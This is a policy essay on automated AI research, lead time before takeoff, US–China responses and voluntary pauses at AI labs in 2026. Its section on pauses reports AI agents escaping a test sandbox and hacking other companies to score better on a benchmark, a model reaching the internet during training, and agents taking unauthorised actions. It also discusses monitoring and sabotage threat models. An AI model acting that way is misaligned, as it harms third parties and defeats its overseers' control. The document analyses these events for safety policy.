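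The threshold held Astra back for about a month at most. This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides when they are sufficient. The restrictions also freed computing power, most of which researchers moved to other models. A self-improvement threshold that worked the same way might change which model did the research without slowing the research much.

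OpenAI was also revising its rules as it reached them. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress. A company has good reason to write safeguards late, when it knows what the model can do. But if it still hasn't written down what a threshold requires when a model reaches it, outsiders have little basis for estimating how much lead time the threshold will add.

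### Thresholds that serve as goals

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

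On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal.

The supporting figures mostly describe how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. Kahn calls this three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially.

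The intern still depended on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. This fits OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but such a system is far from able to run a research programme. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Pachocki said AI could do in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding, but he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

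OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher by 2028 is uncomfortably close to the Critical threshold. Its own framework requires it to halt if it builds a superhuman researcher without adequate safeguards. Meeting the goal wouldn't necessarily cross that threshold, because OpenAI describes the researcher it is aiming for as working under human supervision. But the company has set no date for the safeguards it would need soon afterwards, and it admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

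### Does announcing a milestone attract money and staff?

A dated public target could shorten the lead time by giving managers a reason to move chips and researchers towards it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* included an automated researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. The announcement of target dates may not have caused OpenAI to prioritise automated research, though, because the priority came before the dates. The Information noted at the time of the livestream that companies like OpenAI had wanted an automated researcher for quite a while.

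OpenAI's spending on agents jumped shortly before the September deadline. The median researcher used roughly $160 of computing a day in early July and more than $600 in mid-August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as Astra. This seems more likely than a rush to meet the target, because a better model gives every researcher a reason to use agents more, whether or not the company has a deadline.

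Use of agents also grew faster among researchers than in OpenAI's other teams. A target for automated research could explain this, but so could models that are especially good at coding and running experiments. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the target dates together with a very large plan for computing power, but those chips would serve customers as well as research, so the plan doesn't show whether the targets had an effect. Comparing how OpenAI divided its staff and chips before and after October 2025 would be a proper test, but companies rarely publish such figures.

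Some evidence suggests that publicity draws in other organisations. Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement in June 2026, and *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how companies took advantage of the sudden attention. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, launched a laboratory devoted to self-improving AI. The company may have already planned the laboratory and chosen a good moment to announce it. A small newcomer is also unlikely to bring the first takeoff much closer.

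If a target does attract resources, the extra effort brings the milestone forward, so the warning comes sooner. The lead time from the milestone to takeoff shrinks only if the extra effort continues afterwards. A company may also reach the milestone by training its models on just the tasks that count, before they have the broader ability that the milestone was supposed to indicate. Takeoff would then be further away than the milestone suggested, and people might take the next warning less seriously.

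Targets can draw effort towards safety in the same way. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" one of the successes of its earlier policies, and since February 2026 it has published a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and graded itself against them. By 2 April it had launched the ambitious security research projects on the roadmap, which is much easier than completing them.

The first threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed for automated AI research is the point at which a company would lose more by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They intended it as a deadline for preparing safeguards, and explicitly not as a trigger for action. In April 2025, they estimated that most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A company that started that month would finish after April 2027, and the AI Futures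 Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

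## American warnings in 2026 and China's response

Anthropic's policy mostly lets the company keep developing AI while a competitor is close behind, and some of its competitors are in China. In 2026 Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, each published a warning that AI was starting to speed up its own development. Both said that a real slowdown would have to include developers in other countries. If the warnings made Chinese developers hurry, the warnings may have shortened the lead time that a slowdown was supposed to extend.

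### The June report

Anthropic published internal figures in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic also regularly tests new models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

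Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models propose a next step. A second Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time, so the result depends heavily on which moments Anthropic picked.

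Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the research while people set the direction, or AI could build its own successors. Anthropic thought things were probably heading toward the second.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, which would require a way to check that competitors had stopped. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. It didn't name China or ask for restrictions on chips.

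Some people thought Anthropic was advertising, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered the doubters. Later in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security without giving details. Chinese developers heard within a month that American AI was speeding up and that they might lose access to it, so the effects of the two pieces of news would be hard to separate.

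### The September essay

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown. He used *pacing* to mean improving AI more slowly than companies could, without halting training, so that they had time to make each model safe and outsiders had time to check. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

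Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including against the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

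Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In the essay, Amodei also asked the US government to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his call not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He believed these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global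 Times, 2026).

The two halves of the plan are consistent from the American side, because a wider lead makes it easier for the leader to be cautious, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But China would be agreeing to slow down while its partner tried to push it further behind. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asking what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

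### What the Chinese government said

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". It was answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of *distillation*, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The remark is the best-known Chinese "reply" to Amodei's essay, and Stan presented it as one, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates it three days before the essay. The ministry called distillation a common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to discuss the risks of AI.

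The foreign ministry responded to the essay on 14 September, when a spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. He announced no new spending or research.

Chinese officials had their own reasons to worry about AI. The minister of state security published an essay the same weekend as Amodei's. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political system. The minister wanted China to move faster in setting up a system to manage these risks. China seems to have intended, roughly, to build safeguards quickly without slowing its research.

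Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. This is weak evidence that Amodei's essay brought them together, because the commerce ministry had already mentioned, three days before he published it, an agreement between the two leaders to hold talks on AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that this included always involving people in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that would not slow AI research.

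Trump and Xi remained far apart on broader rules, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over chips were also unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the two leaders met.

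### What state media and advisers said

*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, was much harsher than the foreign ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day it quoted three Chinese experts. One, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, whose models are often cheaper and free to download. Another, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that AI companies raise their valuations by making their technology sound dangerous, but he also thought people should take the long-term risks seriously. The newspaper chose its experts to support a point, so their views are weak evidence of what the government planned to do.

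Articles written for Party officials were more measured. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, discussed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a term the British mathematician Jack Good coined in 1965 for runaway self-improvement. Officials who took the idea seriously might respond by being more careful or by trying to reach an intelligence explosion first.

That month, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's training school for officials, published a less dramatic article by Liu Wenqiang, who runs a research institute that advises the industry ministry. In *构建系统完善的人工智能治理体系* ("Building a complete system of AI governance"), Liu (2026) warned against letting imagined fears about losing control lead to tight restrictions on the uses of intelligent machines. He also argued that stronger models become more dangerous without reliable controls, and that people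 must keep the final say in critical decisions. Liu wrote mostly about how people should use AI and did not say how fast companies should develop it.

At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the forum that he wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Kanchwala (2026) reports their remarks in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*.

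They supported some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted to require companies to report accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said any such rule faces a problem because a company may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. The panel also discussed the channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September, but Kanchwala reports that its status was unclear.

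Advisers can influence the Chinese government but can't commit it to anything. The state news agency's account of the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance") (Xie, 2026), reported speeches about law, education and cooperation but did not mention the rejection of a slowdown. That omission would be odd if Beijing had wanted to announce a refusal.

### Did the warnings speed up Chinese research?

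Chinese companies and universities were working on self-improving AI before either warning. In July 2025 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their automated system proposed, coded and tested new designs for small language models, running 1,773 experiments. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described a path to "artificial superintelligence". In the last stage of that path, models would build their own training systems and improve their own designs.

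In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that she saw a practical way to achieve it.

| Date | Chinese project or plan | Time before Anthropic's June report |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University's automated experiments | About 10 months |
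| September 2025 | Alibaba's plan for self-improving models | About 8 months |
| March 2026 | Xiaomi's prediction of "self-evolution" | At least 2 months |

These dates show that Chinese developers were interested before the warnings, though the warnings could still have led them to increase their effort later. For example, a company could start a project in March and triple its budget in July in response to a warning.

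In August, between the two warnings, Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua and a founder of the AI company Zhipu, argued for more effort on general AI. He called it the commanding height of future industry, admitted that China was still behind, and wanted strong support for research in unexplored areas, according to Guangming Online's *【理论学术动态导读】坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026). The Chinese government had set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 back in 2017, so he was arguing for an existing policy rather than reacting to Anthropic's report.

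Better evidence would be a jump in a company's budget for self-improvement research soon after a warning, with no similar jump in its spending on other work. A record of managers citing the warning as the reason would also help, just as McCone's 1958 letter explains why the Atomic Energy Commission added nuclear tests. No such evidence has become public, though Chinese companies have little reason to publish it.

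Even a clear jump in June would have several possible causes. Anthropic released its Mythos model to the public five days after the report, and a Chinese developer could learn more about the value of automated research by using a better model than by reading a warning. The essay's call for chip restrictions also gave Chinese companies another reason to buy chips early, whatever they believed about takeoff.

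The clearest sign of a racing attitude after the essay came from Trump. Castillo and Chan report that on 13 September he played down calls for the government to slow AI, pointed out that the United States was ahead of China, and said "whoever wins AI, wins". If the leading country's government responds to a warning by refusing to slow down, that matters more for the first takeoff than a speech in Beijing.

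### Racing, negotiating and threatening sabotage

A government that believes a rival is close to takeoff can try to get there first, make a deal or try to stop the rival. The third option is the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. A threatened power could spy on the rival's project, secretly disrupt its training runs, attack its data centres and power supply with malware or, as a last resort, bomb them.

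Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each side expects the other to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence, neither gains by trying. They think this already roughly describes how the great powers stand, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make the situation more stable, they recommend agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and making AI projects more transparent.

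Racing can shorten lead time, and a deal lengthens it if both sides keep their word. But negotiators have to set a date for the deal to start, and the laboratories may rush to do more research before it takes effect, as American weapons scientists did in 1958. A deal to slow research from January could therefore make research faster than ever the autumn before.

The threat of sabotage can lengthen the lead time without an attack if it makes both governments hold back. An actual attack delays the first takeoff by less than it delays the leader. If an attack sets the leader back six months, but the attacker is only two months behind and keeps working, the first takeoff comes two months later than it would have, and in the attacker's country.

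Deterrence also depends on seeing the rival's progress in time. A government that learns of a milestone four months late, as outsiders perhaps did with Anthropic's threshold, may find that takeoff has already begun. Fearing this, it might strike at the first ambiguous sign. The leader has reasons to hide its work or spread it over many sites, which makes such signs harder to interpret. Public warnings can reduce uncertainty, but a nervous rival also learns from them that time is running out.

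Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes a milder threat than sabotage. Salib argues that China won't accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. As a bargaining tool, this differs in an important way from the September essay's plan. Threatened restrictions encourage a deal only if China can avoid them by agreeing to it, and China gains little by agreeing if the United States keeps them anyway to widen its lead.

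### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing undermines itself. A government has reason to race if it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, its rival can see it too and has good reason to attack before it loses. AI that powerful would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, which becomes more likely when they hurry. If they kept control, whoever commanded it could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

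Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

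If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above one half. But if winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*q*, which is always more than 4*q*. The disagreement is largely about whether beating a rival that holds back is better or worse than both sides holding back.

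One reply is that a country far enough ahead could win and still be careful, which would make winning alone more attractive. Amodei wants a wider lead for a similar reason. But if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a country close to a decisive advantage is also the most likely target of sabotage, so a large lead may provide less safety than the country expects.

Governments may also disagree with the premise. Gao and Tang talk about AI mainly as an industry to develop. If Chinese leaders see it the same way, they have little reason either to attack an American project or to make sacrifices for an agreement. They would carry on as before, which is what most of the Chinese statements of 2026 suggest.

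The hardest practical problem is trust, because even if both governments would rather hold back, each needs some confidence that the other is doing so. Anthropic points out that countries took decades to build the systems that verify arms treaties. Better verification would directly raise *q*. Having outside evaluators work in American companies might reassure Beijing a little, though China has made no matching offer.

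### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The most common American objection to pacing is that China would overtake the United States. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Forethought estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. An advantage of that size would leave a lot of room to slow down.

If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a country with nine times its rival's computing power and the same research labour would improve its software three times as fast. It could halve its pace and still move 1.5 times as fast as its rival. Once AI did most of the research, extra chips would also supply extra labour, and the speed advantage could approach nine to one.

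The advantage may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, under two American policies. In one, the government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces limits on renting, smuggling and chip sales. The last column applies Cotra's assumption to Rhodium's figures:

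| Policy and year | US computing power compared with China's | US research pace compared with China's |
|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed, 2027 | 7 times | 2.6 times |
| Renting allowed, 2030 | 3 or 5 times | 1.7 or 2.2 times |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 times | 3.5 times |
| Strict enforcement, 2030 | 5 or 17 times | 2.2 or 4.1 times |

The two figures for 2030 depend on how well China does at making its own chips. In the worst case for the United States, a company that halved its pace would be slightly slower than China in 2030, but it would still be faster in every case for 2027. If takeoff is likely in 2027 or 2028, as recent forecasts suggest, the 2027 figures matter most.

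These ratios warrant caution, partly because smuggled and rented chips are hard to count. Rhodium Group describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of supplying computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department restricted it only in November. American chips also belong to several competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers, while the Chinese government could in principle pool its country's chips for one project. But even if four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have more than twice as much as all of China.

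A bigger objection is that China has stayed close despite having far fewer chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has said that China could catch up this year, according to Global Times.

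These figures probably understate the American lead, because they leave out models that companies use internally. A model can also do well on public benchmarks and still be worse at research.

Even so, a delay of three to seven months is far shorter than would be expected from chips alone. If the United States moved three times as fast as China, the Chinese delay would grow by about eight months every year. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers make up much of the difference by learning from American ones. They can distil American models, read published research and copy features that have proved useful, which saves them many failed experiments.

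### Why China might slow down too

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China. If Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, they will have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. The central question in the dispute is how much less, and a toy calculation shows how large the reduction would need to be.

Suppose the United States needs 12 more months of research to reach takeoff and China, moving at the same pace, needs 18. If the United States then halves its pace, it will need 24 months. If China's pace doesn't change, Chinese developers will get there first, after 18 months. The slowdown would add six months to the lead time, but the United States would lose its lead over China.

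If instead 60% of China's progress comes from learning from American work, its pace falls to 0.7 and it needs almost 26 months. The United States stays ahead, and the slowdown adds the full twelve months. The break-even share is 50%, at which both countries need exactly 24 months. China would overtake the United States only if that share were below about 42% with a gap of seven months, or below 75% with a gap of three months.

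Nobody has measured that share. It is probably high for distillation, which copies abilities directly, and lower for the engineering needed to train a large model on Chinese chips. It would also fall as China caught up, because its developers would have less existing work left to copy.

A successful American crackdown on chips and distillation would slow China down, making an American slowdown safer. It would also make Chinese developers rely more on their own work, so a later American slowdown would hold them back less. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others have argued that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant faster, as Rhodium Group explains. Amodei wants the controls first and global pacing later. By his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was also calling for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If controls encourage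 self-reliance, American companies would do better to slow down soon, while Chinese developers still learn much from them and have few chips of their own.

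## Voluntary pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its research twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after security failures. No law required it to, and no competitor, American or Chinese, had promised to do the same. The halts show how a voluntary slowdown works in practice and how little time a short one adds.

### The August pause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

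OpenAI gave the details four weeks later, on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the breach, it had stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it found that the Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, which gave it a second reason for caution.

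Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. The company gave safety research first access to the new, more secure environments.

After the pause ended, OpenAI kept its new rules, which require monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

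### The September pause

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"), a 2026 article from the Beijing news site 千龙网.

The response was still broader than in August. OpenAI's written argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that proved false, the argument no longer covered other runs that relied on the same controls. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers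 kept running.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after tightening its security and barring internet access during frontier training. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, rather than restarting the run in which the incident happened, and warned that it might pause again.

During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. In November it described other changes, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Teams of OpenAI's own models now try to break out of the training environment to find weaknesses before another model does. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. Each model must also pass a safety review before employees outside the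 research environment can use it, and another before public release.

### What rivals did in those weeks

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

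The two companies' pauses probably overlapped. Altman had publicly discussed OpenAI's pause by the end of July, but Anthropic did not disclose its own until about a month later, so OpenAI could not have relied on it. Anthropic was only the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause, so the others, including Google, had not disclosed any by early September.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have lost many customers. It launched Astra in early September, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This is weak evidence about the pause, because a popular new model could hide the loss of some customers to a rival, and there are no public figures on how many switched. But it suggests that OpenAI was short of chips. A company short of chips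 can use those freed by a training pause to serve paying customers, which makes the pause cheaper.

The September pause was a better test of whether slowing down loses customers, since OpenAI had no launch during it. But it lasted less than two weeks and did not affect the products, so customers had little reason to leave. A longer pause would be riskier. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and customers can notice that kind of delay.

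### How much lead time the pauses added

A pause adds its own length multiplied by the share of research that the company loses and never makes up. OpenAI hasn't published that share, so the table shows three possibilities:

| Pause | Length | A quarter of research lost | Half lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 14 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| September | 11 days | 2.8 days | 5.5 days | 11 days |
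| Both | 25 days | 6.3 days | 12.5 days | 25 days |

Even a quarter may be too high for August. The pause covered one kind of training on one group of models, smaller training runs continued, and researchers may have used some of the freed computing power for other work. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a company that lost a quarter of its computing power for experiments would do only 13% less software research. A 14-day pause would then add about two days.

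The September pause probably held back more research per day, because OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models with tools inside the company. Those models do some of the research, so the pause reduced labour as well as experiments. If it halved both, research would have gone at half speed. However, OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time after it stopped the first run, and announced it only on 25 September, so the full effect may have lasted closer to six days than eleven. OpenAI also lost the work done on the abandoned run, and the size of that loss depends on how far the training had got.

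These figures cover only OpenAI's progress. If Anthropic was ahead, a pause at OpenAI added no lead time unless it also slowed Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic's pause may have mattered more, but the company said only that it lasted several weeks.

The estimate could change because OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the August pause. A two-month delay to a model that would have sped up research matters more than a two-week pause in some training. The delay matters less if the researchers used the same chips to learn something that improved the eventual run.

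OpenAI's monitoring may add more time than either pause. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If that applied to all of a company's experiments and the company had no spare chips, about 83% of its computing power would be left for the experiments. On Cotra's assumption, a year's worth of software research would then take about five weeks longer. The real delay is probably smaller, since OpenAI already monitored some of this work and not all experiments need monitoring. But even a third of five weeks would roughly match the combined delay from the two pauses if they stopped half the research. Unlike a pause, monitoring also keeps slowing research for as long as the rule is in force.

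### The employees' letter of July

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By that evening it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement within hours.

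In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world may need more time for security and oversight but has no way to gain it across all frontier labs. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

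The signatories wanted government backing because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that stops by itself loses ground to its rivals and can't make them stop too. Unlike a group of employees, a government can force unwilling companies to stop, send in inspectors and negotiate with other governments.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses. Nolan quotes one commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The timing counts against this for OpenAI, which had stopped some work immediately after the breach, before the letter came out. The letter may still have made it easier to extend the pause or announce it.

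Endorsing the letter committed the companies to little, since it set no date, capability level or length for a slowdown. Without a specific rule to get ahead of, they also had little reason to rush their research, though they might start to if governments took up the idea.

By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals. Siddiqui reports that he raised the idea at a staff meeting and acknowledged that agreement might be difficult. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that a few days later he backed Amodei's call for pacing and said that the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it.

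The main sponsors of three state AI safety laws wanted the companies to act together immediately. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called coordinated pacing "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The 2023 letter that asked for six months

The best-known earlier appeal was much more demanding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute argued in its letter that companies should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" (text preserved by Longterm Wiki). Elon Musk was among the signatories, according to the blog reallyducksoup (2025).

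No pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July of that year. He may have fully believed the letter and still seen no point in staying out of a race that others were running. The employees described the same problem in 2026.

| | 2023 letter | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | An immediate pause | Tools for slowing down later |
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories | The US government |
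| Length of slowdown | At least six months | None stated |
| Starting point | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None stated |

The 2026 signatories had better evidence, because AI agents had just attacked real companies, and many of the signatories worked on the systems they were worried about. They also asked for much less, so their employers' support doesn't show that those employers would have accepted a six-month pause.

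Even a successful pause in 2023 might not have lengthened the lead time. If it had delayed all AI research by six months, the milestones of 2026 and any later takeoff would both have come six months later, with the same interval between them. Governments would have had six more months to prepare, but those months would have come before the warning. By contrast, a six-month pause after a milestone lengthens the lead time by up to six months.

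### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay a model's release, but if several companies agree to delay, a court could treat this like an agreement to limit output, because customers would wait longer for better products and couldn't get them from a competitor.

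On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives can favour the same policy without making one. OpenAI's September pause would be poor evidence of an agreement, because it began two days after the lawsuit was filed and OpenAI had its own reason for pausing.

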